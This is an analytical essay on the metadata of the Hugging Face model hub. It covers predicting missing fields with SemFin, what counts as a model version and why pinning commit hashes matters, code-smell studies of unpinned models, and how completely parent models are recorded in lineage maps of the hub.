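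A semantic fingerprint combines a model's tags with the names of the settings in its configuration file. It leaves out the settings' values, but the names alone are quite informative. GPT-2 files, for example, use `n_layer` and `n_head` where many other families use `num_hidden_layers` and `num_attention_heads`. A derived model's file usually keeps nearly all of its parent's setting names (98.2% on average), so the few that differ are a clue to how the developers changed the model. Quantization tends to add settings such as `quantization_config.bits`, while a model adapted to classify text often gains `problem_type`.

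The researchers removed rare tags and any setting names that most models share. To stop the classifiers from copying the answer, they also deleted any item that exactly matched a label they wanted to predict. That left 408 features, and they gave the rarer ones more weight. For each field, they trained a separate classifier made of many small decision trees. They tested SemFin on 16,579 models for which all five fields were known, and compared it with two methods that take a vote among a model's relatives, such as its parent or other models derived from the same parent.

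| Field | Missing in the dataset | SemFin's accuracy | Better of the two voting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | 0% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Software library | 1.7% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Task | 0%, by selection | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Reuse method | 52.7% | 83.2% | 68.0% |
| Licence | 59.6% | 74.2% | 67.6% |

The voting figures exclude models with too few known relatives to vote, up to 16.6% of the test set. SemFin produces a label for every model with a configuration file, which is an advantage for isolated packages. However, it does best on fields that are almost never missing and worst on the two that are missing more than half the time. The task field has no gaps only because the researchers excluded models without a task tag, which made up 50.8% of their original snapshot.

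Even the lower figures may be too high. The reuse-method labels come from keywords such as "merged", "4bit" or "ft" in the configuration file, tags and package name, so "missing" means none of these keywords appeared. A package that someone distilled and then quantized gets only one of the two labels. The researchers kept some tags that nearly contain the answer, such as "text-generation-inference" when the task is text generation, and they acknowledge that accuracy would be lower without them.

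Ajibode and colleagues could test SemFin only on models whose uploaders had filled in the fields, and uploaders who leave a licence blank may well differ from those who state one. After SemFin filled the gaps, the share of lineages in which every model had the Apache 2.0 licence fell from 59.0% to 34.6%. Ajibode and colleagues conclude that missing data had hidden a wider variety of licences. They may be right, but a quarter of SemFin's licence predictions were wrong even on the test set, so some of the variety could come from its errors.

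Uploaders could also easily deceive SemFin on purpose, by adding configuration entries that push it towards the answer they want. The researchers argue that developers can't arbitrarily alter a configuration file without breaking the model. But they also found files with settings such as `merged_models` and `capabilities`, which look more like notes than anything the loading software needs, so uploaders may be able to add such entries freely.

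### When a guess is better than a gap

Whether a guessed field is better than an empty one depends on what users do with it. Acting on guesses saves effort overall if a wrong guess wastes less than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the effort a correct one saves, where *p* is the accuracy. For the task field, *p* is 0.913, so a wrong guess can waste up to about ten times what a correct one saves. Wrong guesses easily stay under this limit when they only feed a search filter, because users will try the model anyway and soon notice that it does the wrong job.

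For licences, the limit is only about 2.9 times. A correct guess saves someone an email to the uploader, while a wrong one could lead a company to build a product on a model it has no right to use commercially. If the test accuracy held for all 188,976 models without a stated licence, about 49,000 predictions would be wrong.

A licence is also a permission, and software can't grant it for the owner. Some uploaders leave the licence field empty because they never chose a licence. SemFin can't predict this because the researchers trained it only on models with a stated licence, so it always outputs one of ten licences or "other". An empty field is better than a guess for anyone deciding whether they may use a model, since it at least prompts them to ask.

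Predicted labels are safer in studies of the whole hub, where no single prediction decides the result, as long as the errors don't all skew in the same direction. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examines how well the hub's metadata can fill an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, origins and licences. The study still left missing and inconsistent fields unchanged, because they were part of what it measured.

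The best time for software to suggest labels is probably during the upload, when the uploader can correct mistakes. Both Jiang and colleagues and Ajibode and colleagues propose this. Busy uploaders may accept whatever the form suggests, so a hub that does this should record which values a person entered and which came from software. Otherwise, later classifiers will be trained on earlier classifiers' guesses as if uploaders had written them.

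## What counts as a version of a model

Owners can replace the files in a package without changing its name, as Unsloth did with its copy of Qwen3.8-27B, so a label that was right when the uploader wrote it can be wrong a month later. Anyone who wants to check a label, repeat a result or trace a fault therefore needs to know which state of the package they have. People use "version" for several things on a model hub, and only one of them always refers to the same files.

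### Names, branches, tags and hashes

Hugging Face stores each package as a Git repository, which records the history of its files. Each time the owner saves a change, Git creates a commit and computes a 40-character hash from the files and the history before them. Changing a single weight produces a new hash, and so does fixing a typo in the model card.

A branch is a name for the newest commit in a line of work, and it moves forward with every new commit. The default branch is usually `main`. A tag, such as `v1.0`, is a name for one particular commit. Owners normally leave tags alone, but they can delete a tag and recreate it on a different commit. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists branches, tags, commit hashes and pull requests (proposed changes) as possible values for `revision`, an optional setting in the download command. Without this setting, the library downloads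 from `main`.

Git does not interpret the version marks in repository names. In `l3utterfly/mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4`, for example, "v4" is the developer's own mark, while "v0.1" is the version of the Mistral model the developer started from. Many publishers also create a new repository, with a separate history, for each version. By convention, each repository on the hub holds a single checkpoint (one saved set of weights), and Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions* recommends a new repository for any checkpoint trained on a different dataset.

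| Mark | Example | Can it lead to different files later? |
|---|---|---|
| Version in the name | `layla-v4` | Yes, if the owner uploads new files |
| Separate repository | `l3utterfly/mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4` | Yes, for the same reason |
| Branch | `main` | Yes, with every commit |
| Tag | `v1.0` | Only if the owner moves it |
| Commit hash | `877b84a8f93f…` | No |

### Two teams and one name

Suppose a company publishes `acme/ticket-sorter`, a model that sorts customers' messages into complaints, refunds and questions. A billing team starts using it on 3 March and pins the newest commit, so its code always requests that commit by its hash. A sales team loads the model by the same name on 3 April without setting a revision.

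| Date | Newest commit on `main` | Billing team loads | Sales team loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | `1f0c…` | `1f0c…` | |
| 20 March | `9ab4…` (retrained weights) | | |
| 3 April | `9ab4…` | | `9ab4…` |
| 2 May | `c27e…` (corrected tokenizer) | | |
| 5 May, both add a server | `c27e…` | `1f0c…` | `c27e…` |

In April both teams think they are running the same model, but one team's copy may label a message "refunds" while the other's labels it "complaints". Neither team has made a mistake in its own code, so the cause could take a while to find. By 5 May the sales team's first server may still be running the April files while its new one runs the May files, so a customer's message could get a different label depending on which server receives it.

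The billing team has the same files on both servers, but it still has the tokenizer error that the publisher corrected on 2 May. Pinning means somebody has to watch for new commits, test them and move the pin.

If the sales team prefers to follow `main`, it can at least log the exact commit that each server loads at startup. An answer in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* distinguishes the revision a caller requests from the commit it resolves to. Logging the commit would have let the team see within minutes that its two servers differed.

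### What a pinned hash leaves open

A pin covers one download from one repository, but running a model often requires several downloads. *Silent Injection*, by Hinds and Kammel, includes sample code for safe loading that sets separate revisions for the model and its tokenizer. If a developer pins only the model, a later change to the tokenizer can give the old weights the wrong token IDs. An adapter and its base model also need separate pins. Some packages take their Python code from a different repository, and developers can pin that code in Transformers with the separate `code_revision` setting.

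The software on the user's machine can also change. For instance, Hugging Face changed the nllb tokenizer in 2023, so the same pinned files can produce different input for the model under older and newer versions of Transformers. A developer who needs repeatable results has to pin the library as well. Even that may not be enough, because factors such as quantization and hardware can also alter a model's behaviour, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026).

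A pinned version also can't be downloaded once its repository is gone. When Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues rechecked the 52,227 language models in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), only 95, or about 1 in 550, had become unreachable, probably because their owners had deleted or renamed them. But losing a base model can affect everything built on it. Ajibode and colleagues want hubs to make published models hard to withdraw. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, and to keep a copy that they could pass on if the licence allows. Companies can do the same without waiting for the hubs.

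### How publishers mark versions

Ajibode and colleagues studied versions before the work on SemFin, which has the same lead author. They collected 196,211 language models from Hugging Face in March 2024 and kept those whose base model and size they could identify.

They read 384 of the names by hand and found 148 naming conventions, where a convention is a particular combination of kinds of information. `Experiment27-7B`, for instance, combines an arbitrary identifier with a size. Only 20 of the conventions appeared at least three times, so a larger sample would almost certainly have produced more than 148.

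A search of all 52,227 names for version marks, counted as a "v" followed by a number, matched 3,471 (6.64%). This figure is rough because the search misses names like `ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1`, which has a version number but no "v". It also counts `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-4-bit`, where "v0.2" is the version of the original Mistral model and the compressed copy has no mark of its own. Still, the true count would have to be more than seven times as large for most names to have a version.

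Ajibode and colleagues also counted 1,282,874 file changes in the commit histories, of which 524,419 (40.87%) were to weight files. They divided the 3,471 names with a version mark by the number of weight-file changes to estimate that names reflect only 0.66% of those changes. By that estimate, more than 99% of changes to weight files had no matching version mark, though the paper's abstract could be misread as putting the figure at 40.87%.

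That comparison probably overstates the problem. A repository has one name at a time, so even a careful owner could not use it to mark a dozen successive changes. Publishers often split a large model into many weight files, so one update can be counted many times. Some training software also uploads unfinished weights at intervals during a run. Most of the 524,419 changes were probably not releases worth numbering. But a user who downloaded from `main` during such a run may have received unfinished weights, and only the commit hash would identify them afterwards.

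The researchers tested whether the version marks in model names matched the changes to the models. They called marks such as v2 major and marks such as v1.3 minor, as in ordinary software. For a random sample of 330 major and 288 minor versions, they looked for an earlier or later version under the same owner. They found none for 57% of the major versions and 65% of the minor ones. Some owners may have deleted the other versions, and in other cases there may never have been any. One of the paper's examples is `vicuna-33b-v1.3`, where v1.3 may well refer to the Vicuna project as a whole and not to this size of model.

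For the pairs they did find, they compared the contents of the two repositories.

| What differed between the two versions | Major versions | Minor versions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13% | 0% |
| Size of the weight files | 67% | 48% |
| Model card | 71% | 80% |

The differences in base model and weight files are statistically significant, so major marks are associated to some extent with bigger changes. However, the researchers compared the sizes of the weight files, not their contents, because computing checksums for so many large files would have taken too long. Retraining usually changes the values of the weights but not how many there are, so the file stays about the same size. Many pairs that seemed to have the same weights may have had completely different ones.

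The researchers then read the documentation of the pairs whose weight files had changed in size (71 major and 40 minor) and sorted the differences into nine categories. In six of them, including dataset, performance and architecture, they found no significant difference between major and minor versions. The exceptions were configuration, licence and a mixed category of other changes. They conclude that publishers often choose version numbers arbitrarily.

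This may be true, but the evidence is limited. With only 40 minor pairs, the tests could easily have missed real differences. The result for architecture is also hard to reconcile with the table above, because that category includes changes of base model, which occurred only in major versions. Version numbers seem to be a weak guide to what changed. A new major number gives users some reason to suspect a new base model, although 87% of major pairs kept the old one. The documentation doesn't always help either. For `Superswallow-70b`, the README files of v0.2 and v0.3 differed only in the model's name.

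### Could version numbers signal compatibility?

In ordinary software, many developers follow a convention called semantic versioning, in which a version consists of three numbers, such as 2.4.1. They raise the first number when a change may break programs that use the software, the second when they add something compatible, and the third when they fix an error without affecting compatibility. Ajibode and colleagues would like something similar for models. Their argument goes roughly like this:

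1. Published models keep changing, and other people's products depend on them.
2. A developer who sees a new version has to decide whether to adopt it, and needs to know whether it could break the product.
3. Semantic versioning gives software developers this information. It works because a program has a contract with its users, a description of what they can rely on, and developers can compare each change with it.
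4. Changes to models also differ in how much they disturb users, and publishers know what they changed, so they could sort their changes in the same way.
5. Publishers should therefore number their models by compatibility, and hubs should provide the fields and tools to do it.

The claim that publishers could sort their changes in the same way is the weak point because, as Ajibode and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has agreed on what compatibility means for a model. They suggest that fine-tuning on a new dataset should usually count as a minor change and replacing the base model as a bigger one, but they also point out that a small adjustment to the training settings can have large effects on users.

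Retraining fits the scheme badly because the publisher can't know which teams' products it will break. Suppose the old `ticket-sorter` labels 900 of 1,000 test messages correctly and the retrained one labels 920 correctly. The new model may have corrected 50 of the old model's errors and made 30 new ones. This is an improvement for most users, but a breaking change for a team whose product depends on those 30 messages.

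If the contract covers every answer the model gives, practically every retraining breaks it, so publishers would only ever raise the first number. If it covers only the format of the input and output, retraining rarely breaks it, and a model could behave very differently after a minor update. Michaelov and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which performance on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60%.

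A more limited versioning scheme is still possible despite this objection. A publisher can check whether a new version accepts the same input, uses the same tokenizer, returns the same set of labels, fits in the same memory and has the same licence. Version numbers could signal changes to any of these, which would prevent some failures. For changes in behaviour, it would be more useful to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and publish how many answers changed. Users would still have to test the model on their own data.

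Ajibode and colleagues propose tools that would suggest a version number by comparing two releases' configuration, architecture, performance, datasets and software dependencies. They don't settle how such a tool should weigh, for example, a gain in accuracy against a change of tokenizer. They also consider replacing the single number with a set of fields for at least the identifier, base model, size and training method. These fields would describe a model better than most names do now. But if a developer retrained the same base model by the same method, the new model could behave differently and still have the same entries, unless the identifier changed.

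Ajibode and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no dedicated field for version information. The hub now has a field for some of this information, `new_version`, which is described in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. A model's owner adds it to the header of the older version's model card to name the newer version. The card for version 3 of the layla model, for instance, names the version 4 package. The older page then displays a banner with a link to the newer one. This connects versions kept in separate repositories, and that separation was one of the problems in their sample. The field doesn't show what changed or whether the new version is compatible, and it depends on the owner going back to edit the old card.

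### Unpinned models as a defect in code

Developers who use a model on a company's servers also choose between names whose underlying model can change and names that are fixed. OpenAI can point `gpt-4o` at a newer model, whereas `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` refers to one dated snapshot. Michaelov and colleagues list three snapshots of GPT-4o and note that the default version may have changed with each release.

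A dated snapshot gives users less certainty than a commit hash. They can't inspect the files or keep a copy, and the provider may change other parts of the system, such as filters or hidden instructions. Providers also retire old snapshots. Both 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number comparison are gone, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

Software engineers have begun to treat an unpinned model as a code smell, a habit that makes software worse without necessarily being a bug. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, define five code smells in programs that call language models, including "No Model Version Pinning", which covers both hosted models and models from hubs. They argue that an unpinned model makes a program harder to maintain and less reliable, because the program's behaviour can change while its code stays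 the same.

The researchers wrote a tool that looks for these habits in Python code without running it, and applied it to 200 open-source projects. It found unpinned models in 72 (36%). It raised 2,472 alerts, an average of about 34 per affected project, probably because developers copy the same short name from one call to the next. The researchers checked 23 alerts by hand and judged 22 to be correct. With so few checks, the true share of correct alerts could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. They did not measure how many unpinned models the tool missed, so the real number of affected projects could be higher.

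*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) extends the same group's work and covers nine habits and 692 projects. At least one of the habits occurred in 73.5% of the projects. This time the researchers also measured what the tool missed, using a sample of 381 files they had checked by hand. Across all nine habits, 91.3% of the tool's alerts were correct, and it found 71.8% of the cases. It probably missed some cases because it examines each Python file separately. If a project keeps its model names in a settings file, the tool may not be able to tell whether they are pinned.

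Hinds and Kammel looked specifically at downloads from Hugging Face and got a much more alarming result. They scanned the 1,668 repositories among GitHub's top 50,000 open-source repositories that used Hugging Face's libraries, and classed 1,618 (97%) as unsafe, 48 as partially safe and 2 as safe. They give no accuracy figure for the scan.

The gap between 36% and 97% comes at least partly from different definitions. Mahmoudi and colleagues accept a dated snapshot as a pin, and many of the programs they have in mind call hosted models, for which dated names are easy to find. Hinds and Kammel accept only a commit hash, so they count a download that uses the tag `v1.0` as unsafe. They also include datasets, tokenizers and single files. Their stricter standard suits the threat they have in mind, an attacker who takes over a publisher's account and replaces a trusted model with a harmful one.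 Such an attacker could move a tag as easily as a branch, but could not change the files behind an existing hash.

An unpinned model causes trouble only if its publisher changes it. These studies did not follow projects to see how often that happened, so the 36% and 97% figures do not measure harm. Mahmoudi and colleagues left the effect on software quality to future work. For a demonstration or a tutorial, always using the newest version may even be better, because the user gets corrections automatically.

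Developers can now check their code with Bandit, a free tool that looks for security problems in Python programs. Its rule *B615* gives a medium-severity warning for any Hugging Face download that specifies no revision, or only a branch or tag. Hinds contributed the rule, which was added in version 1.8.6, released on 3 July (Bandit, 2025). Adding the commit hash usually takes one extra setting per download, so this is less work to fix than most security problems.

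### A record that others can follow

Researchers have a particular reason to keep exact records, because others may want to repeat their work years later. For example, in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) tested whether 15 open models could manage traffic between web servers. Every 10 seconds, each model received error rates for each server and could send less traffic to the faulty ones. Models with at least about 3 billion active parameters (the weights used to process each piece of text) generally did well, while smaller ones were unreliable.

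There were exceptions on both sides of that threshold. Gemma 4 E2B did well with 2 billion active parameters, and Granite 4.0 Micro did not with 3 billion. A reader who wants to check these cases needs the same files, and an appendix to the paper lists all 15. These are three of the entries:

| Repository | Number format | Commit | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unsloth/Qwen3-0.6B-GGUF` | BF16 | `50968a4` | 23 June 2025 |
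| `unsloth/gemma-4-E2B-it-GGUF` | BF16 | `fd2ea40` | 11 April 2026 |
| `ibm-granite/granite-4.0-micro-GGUF` | F16 | `397e2dc` | 7 October 2025 |

The number format matters because a GGUF repository often contains the same model at several levels of compression, all under one commit. Chauhan and Pendyala also list the settings that control randomness in the models' answers, along with the graphics card and software they used to run the models. They warn that results may differ with other software.

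The record gives only the first seven characters of each commit hash, which is a small practical flaw because Hugging Face's download library accepts only the full hash. A reader can find the rest in the repository's history, but only while the repository exists. Twelve of the 15 repositories belong to Unsloth, so the record identifies Unsloth's copies exactly, but readers must rely on Unsloth's account of how those copies relate to the original models. If the record also included a checksum for each file, readers could verify a copy from any source, even after the original repository had disappeared.

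## Which parent models are recorded and which are missing

Most of what Hugging Face records about a model's parents comes from one optional line in the model card.

### How a parent gets recorded

That line is the `base_model` field in the card's header. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* gives this example:

`base_model: HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta`

The uploader of a merged model lists two or more parents. The hub infers whether a model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge, and the uploader can override the inferred type with a separate field, `base_model_relation`. The hub shows the parent on the model's page and lets users search for everything derived from a given model.

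These links form a family tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 147 models in five generations. IBM's original had 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the 18 had children of their own.

Configuration files can also contain traces of a parent.

| Record | Who or what writes it | If it is wrong |
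|---|---|---|
| `base_model` in the model card | The uploader or upload software | The model still runs |
| Relation type | The hub, unless the uploader sets it | The model still runs |
| Family tree | The hub, from the two fields above | The model still runs |
| `_name_or_path` in `config.json` | The software that saved the model | The model usually still runs |
| Parent's name in `adapter_config.json` | The software that trained the adapter | The adapter may not load or may work badly |

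The file that Ajibode and colleagues reproduce from the chatbot package `bigjoedata/rockchatbot` has "microsoft/DialoGPT-small" in its `_name_or_path` field, which suggests that the chatbot's maker started from Microsoft's dialogue model. But the field only records where the software loaded the model from, which may be a folder on the uploader's computer. For adapters, `adapter_config.json` usually lists the base model, according to a comment in the code of llama.cpp, ggml-org's program for running models locally. This is probably more reliable than the other records, because loading software uses it to find the weights the adapter needs.

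Upload software often fills in `base_model`, but it may only copy what the developer typed, as a publishing tool from the AI company Thinking Machines does. If the folder already contains a model card, the tool keeps it and logs a warning, so the published card could list an outdated parent model.

Other people can propose a correction, but the package's owner has to accept it. nielsr, a Hugging Face employee, proposed one in *Add metadata and improve model card* for a package without the `base_model` field. Another employee, julien-c, suggested the field to the uploader bartowski in *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, and bartowski replied, "I'll have to include that from now on". Some parent models are missing simply because the uploader didn't know about the field.

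*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the field naming a model's parent as optional and unverified, and Hugging Face's documentation doesn't mention any approval by the parent's owner. An uploader could therefore name a famous model as the parent to appear in searches for its derivatives, or leave the field empty to hide an embarrassing one. Even a correct entry contains only a package name and no revision, so if the parent's owner later replaces the weights, the entry doesn't show which weights the child came from.

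### What the declared links add up to

For *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1,817,398 public models on the hub on 25 June 2025. About 31% had at least one declared link, as parent or child, and these models accounted for 88% of all downloads.

A model counts as connected as soon as someone else names it as a parent, even if its own card is empty. Models named as parents accounted for 82% of downloads and derived models for about 15%, with some models in both groups. The 88% therefore largely reflects developers building on popular models.

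Chen and colleagues give 540,838 as both the number of declared relations and the number of derived models. The two numbers are unlikely to be equal, because 12,799 of the derived models are merges, which normally have at least two parents each. The figure equals the sum of the fine-tuned, quantized and merged models, so it is probably the number of models, and the number of relations is probably somewhat higher. Fine-tuning (including adapters) produced 79% of the derived models, quantization 19% and merging 2%.

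The map has 25,184 families, each with one root model, and 80% of them have five members or fewer. The ten largest contain almost a third of all connected models. The largest, with 32,554 members, descends from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. Chen and colleagues attribute its popularity to its size and general ability. In their weekly counts, however, this family gained only 25 members between the first and last snapshots, while the family of the image generator FLUX.1-dev gained about 10,000. The families of Qwen1.5-1.8B and Google's Gemma 2B shrank slightly. Most descendants of the Qwen and Gemma models probably came from earlier bursts of uploads, so a large family is weak evidence that developers still rely on its root.

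The statistics also make chains of descent look longer than they are for a typical model. The average chain length is 6, but Chen and colleagues count every path from a root to a final model separately. A merge of ten parents creates at least ten paths, and models built on the merge multiply them again. This is probably why merges dominate 48.5% of the chains even though they produce only 2% of derived models.

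The longest chain has about 40 steps and ends in a model called `command-r-1-layer`. Every step is labeled "fine-tune", but the name suggests that somebody removed the network's layers one at a time. The hub has no relation type for removing layers.

### What uploaders leave out

To find out how complete the declarations are, Chen and colleagues sampled 378 of the text-generation models in the top 10% by downloads. Two of the researchers looked up each model's origin in places such as developers' websites and GitHub, and a third settled disagreements.

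| What the card declared | What the researchers found | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A parent | Correct | 172 |
| A parent | Wrong parent or relation type | 5 |
| No parent | The model had one | 79 |
| No parent | The model had none | 122 |

Of the 177 declarations, 172 were correct (97%), but those 172 covered only 69% of the 251 true relations. A user can usually trust a declared parent, at least for popular models. An empty field is much less informative, since 39% of the models without a declared parent had one.

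The 97% may slightly understate how often the recorded parent is right, because one of the paper's examples of a bad entry has the correct parent and is wrong only about the relation type. The entry, `mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B`, is labeled a "fine-tune" but is a copy of Alibaba's model in another file format.

The 69% figure is probably too high. The researchers could find only parents that someone had publicly documented, so they would count a model as having no parent if its maker had concealed the parent everywhere. The sample also covers only popular text models, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 63% to 74%.

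Well-known publishers also leave the `base_model` field blank. Google's `gemma-2b-it` had no link to the model it was fine-tuned from. Chen and colleagues also blame the short list of relation types. Qdrant's `bge-small-en-v1.5-onnx-Q`, for example, is a quantized copy in a different file format, and no single type covers both changes. The short list explains some wrong types, but it explains missing parents less well, because an uploader can fill in `base_model` without describing every change. Some uploaders seem to invent their own types. The relation column in the data table for *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* has 11 distinct values, while the hub's documentation lists four.

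The sampled cards also lacked a licence for 28% of the models, a performance result for 83%, and a training dataset citation for 77% of the models for which one was relevant. When prompt templates and parent models are included, 363 of the 378 models had at least one of the five items missing or wrong.

Chen and colleagues want Hugging Face to enforce stricter requirements and add types for pruning, distillation and format conversion. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) argues that forcing people to document models is "doomed to fail". It compares this to documenting code, which everyone recommends but few people do, and adds that new rules would not help with the millions of models already online. It proposes having software infer the missing links from the weights instead.

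Their point about existing models is hard to answer. For new uploads, though, the program that fine-tunes or quantizes a model has to load the parent first, so it could record the parent's name and commit without requiring uploaders to write it themselves. This would prevent many of the omissions that happen because people forget, but an uploader could still delete the entry afterwards.

### From one link to a whole chain

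Someone who wants to trace a model back to its origin needs every link in the chain. If each link is recorded with probability 0.69, independently of the others, the probability that a three-link chain is complete is

0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.33.

Two out of three such chains would have a gap somewhere. With six links, only about 11% would be complete.

The 33% estimate assumes that links are recorded independently, which is doubtful. Neighbouring links often have the same uploader or come from the same software, and a tool that fills in the field at one step will probably do so at the next. If half of all families recorded 95% of their links and the other half recorded 43%, the average would still be 69%, but about 47% of three-link chains would be complete. That share would be 69% if every family recorded either all of its links or none, and only 7% if no chain had more than one gap. Gaps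 seem more likely to cluster than to spread evenly, so on this ground 33% is probably too low.

But the 0.69 comes from popular models, and models late in a chain are usually obscure. Chen and colleagues divided each chain into thirds and found an average of 469,382 downloads per model in the first third and 1,029 in the last. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's. If uploaders of obscure models skip the parent field more often, fewer chains are complete than calculated. Nobody has audited whole chains, so 33% is best treated as an illustration.

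A missing parent record is also hard to notice. Because `gemma-2b-it` had no declared parent, it looked like the root of its own family. A user tracing one of its derivatives would have reached a Google model with no parent and had good reason to stop there, missing the original Gemma 2B and any warning on its page.

### When a parent disappears

Chen and colleagues also tracked weekly changes in the map, but their paper gives two observation periods. The methods section gives 13 weeks, from 1 March to 1 June 2025, while the results section gives 17 weekly snapshots, from 12 March to 2 July. The second period is almost certainly the right one for the results, because the researchers took their snapshots on Wednesdays and that period contains 17 Wednesdays. The FLUX.1-dev family is also larger in the final snapshot than in the map of 25 June, which fits a date in July.

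| Average per week | Added | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 27,311 | 6,190 |
| Models without a declared link | 19,687 | 4,367 |
| Models with a declared link | 7,624 | 1,823 |
| Base models | 192 | 127 |

*HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) separately counted about 3,843 additions and 779 deletions a day between 25 June and 15 July 2025, or roughly 26,900 and 5,450 a week. These figures support the overall rates.

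Base models made up only about 2% of deletions, but the 127 that disappeared in an average week had 299 direct children. Including later generations, 528 models a week lost the record of their ancestry. Over the 16 weeks between the first and last snapshots, that comes to about 8,400 models, or 1.5% of all connected models, assuming no model is counted twice.

When a parent model is deleted, the effect on a child model depends on how the developer made the child. An adapter can't run without its base model, so only people who kept a copy of the base can still use it. A fully fine-tuned or quantized model has its own weights and keeps working, but its users can no longer read the parent's card, check the parent's licence or compare the two sets of weights. Its `base_model` entry also leads to a page that no longer exists.

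Some of these parents may still exist, because a package also drops out of the public list when its owner renames it or makes it private. Comparing two lists of names doesn't by itself distinguish these cases from deletion.

The metadata records updates even less often. Chen and colleagues used keywords such as "fix" or "checkpoint" in commit descriptions to identify 145,445 models (8%) with a substantive change after their first upload. Only 1,899 packages used the `new_version` field, which is 0.1% of all models on the hub and equal to 1.3% of the number of updated models. In one place, the paper wrongly describes the 0.1% as a share of updated models.

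Even 1.3% isn't a fair measure of neglect, because an owner who corrects a file within a package has no reason to use a field that links to another package. The finding still matters to anyone who has built on a model, because no card field shows that the model's files have changed, so they have to watch the commit history.

### What other maps count as a link

Researchers have drawn several other maps of the hub, and these differ mainly in what counts as a link.

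| Map | What counts as a link |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A declared parent |
| Laufer and colleagues | A declared parent; only fine-tuning for their comparison of relatives |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Any change that turns one model's weights into another's, whether or not anyone declared it |
| Rahman and colleagues | A declared parent, a parent mentioned in the card's text, or a dataset |

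Horwitz and colleagues have the most ambitious definition, but they too had to start from declared parents to draw their map. Their published picture shows about 63,000 models. For the rest of the atlas, they propose recovering the missing links from the models' weights.

The number of links in a map of related models can depend heavily on how "related" is defined. *ModelTables* (2025), a collection of tables from model cards, treats two models as related if one declares the other as its parent, if one card links to the other, or if both have the same parent. The last rule adds many pairs, because 500 children of one model form 124,750 sibling pairs. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent-child fine-tuning links and almost 120 million sibling pairs. Shared parentage is useful for finding similar models, but a problem in one sibling extends to another only if it came from their parent.

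Three estimates of how many models declare a parent are consistent with each other, but a fourth is much lower. Horwitz and colleagues put the share below 30%, Chen and colleagues' map contains 540,838 derived models (29.8%), and Bin Adil and Aamir report that over 60% of models document no parentage. Rahman and colleagues write that only 50,156 models (2.79%) provide a "model tree", although their own graph contains more than 300,000 derived models. Their figure is close to the 49,648 models that Chen and colleagues found with at least one declared child, so they may have counted pages that list descendants.

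Rahman and colleagues' graph has 402,654 nodes, including 68,634 datasets, and 462,524 links. They collected it five days after Chen and colleagues collected the data for their map, and the two have similar numbers of merges and quantized models. But Rahman and colleagues' graph has fewer than half as many fine-tunes and adapters, about 194,000 compared with 427,000. They set out to study language models, which would explain why FLUX.1-dev is missing from their top ten, but not why Qwen1.5-0.5B is. Qwen1.5-0.5B has over 32,000 direct children in Chen and colleagues' map, while the tenth model in Rahman and colleagues' list has 3,118 descendants.

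Their dataset links may also be unreliable. The most used "dataset", Mistral-v0.1, has what looks like a model's name and was supposedly used to train exactly 300 fine-tunes, 300 adapters and 300 merges. Such round numbers suggest a limit in the data collection. Extracting parents from phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2" could recover links that uploaders left out of the header, but the paper doesn't report how often the extracted parents were correct.

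All these maps omit models that influenced another model without passing on any weights. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, a tool for finding them. It reads a model's technical reports, model cards and code, then does the same for every model and dataset they mention. A model counts as a direct dependency if it affected another's training, for instance by writing, filtering or transcribing the training data. Models that only guided the developers' decisions, such as those used to evaluate drafts, count as indirect dependencies.

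ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies for four language-model releases, each supported by a source, in chains of up to eight steps. One chain leads from the small language model SmolLM3 to its mathematics dataset, then to the classifier that selected the texts, and finally to a Llama model that helped train the classifier. A `base_model` entry would not show this chain. Even the models' developers were unaware of some of the dependencies. Adhikesaven and colleagues call their result a lower bound because the tool finds only what somebody has disclosed. For the same reason, a model whose developer discloses little can appear to have fewer dependencies than one whose developer discloses more.

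### Reading the parent's name in the card

When the header is empty, the text below it may still contain the parent's name. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) measured how well simply reading the text identifies the parent. It examined HuggingBench, a set of tests based on a December 2024 copy of the hub's records. In one of the tests, a program must rank candidate parents for a derived model.

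The best published method for predicting a model's parent was TransE, which learns a list of numbers for each model and each type of relation, so that a child's numbers plus the relation's numbers come close to the parent's. Podstawski compared it with a program that needs no training. The program extracts model names from the text of the child's model card, excluding the header, and ranks them in order of appearance.

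The score is the mean reciprocal rank over the 2,055 test cases. In each case, a method gets 1 point if it ranks the true parent first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on.

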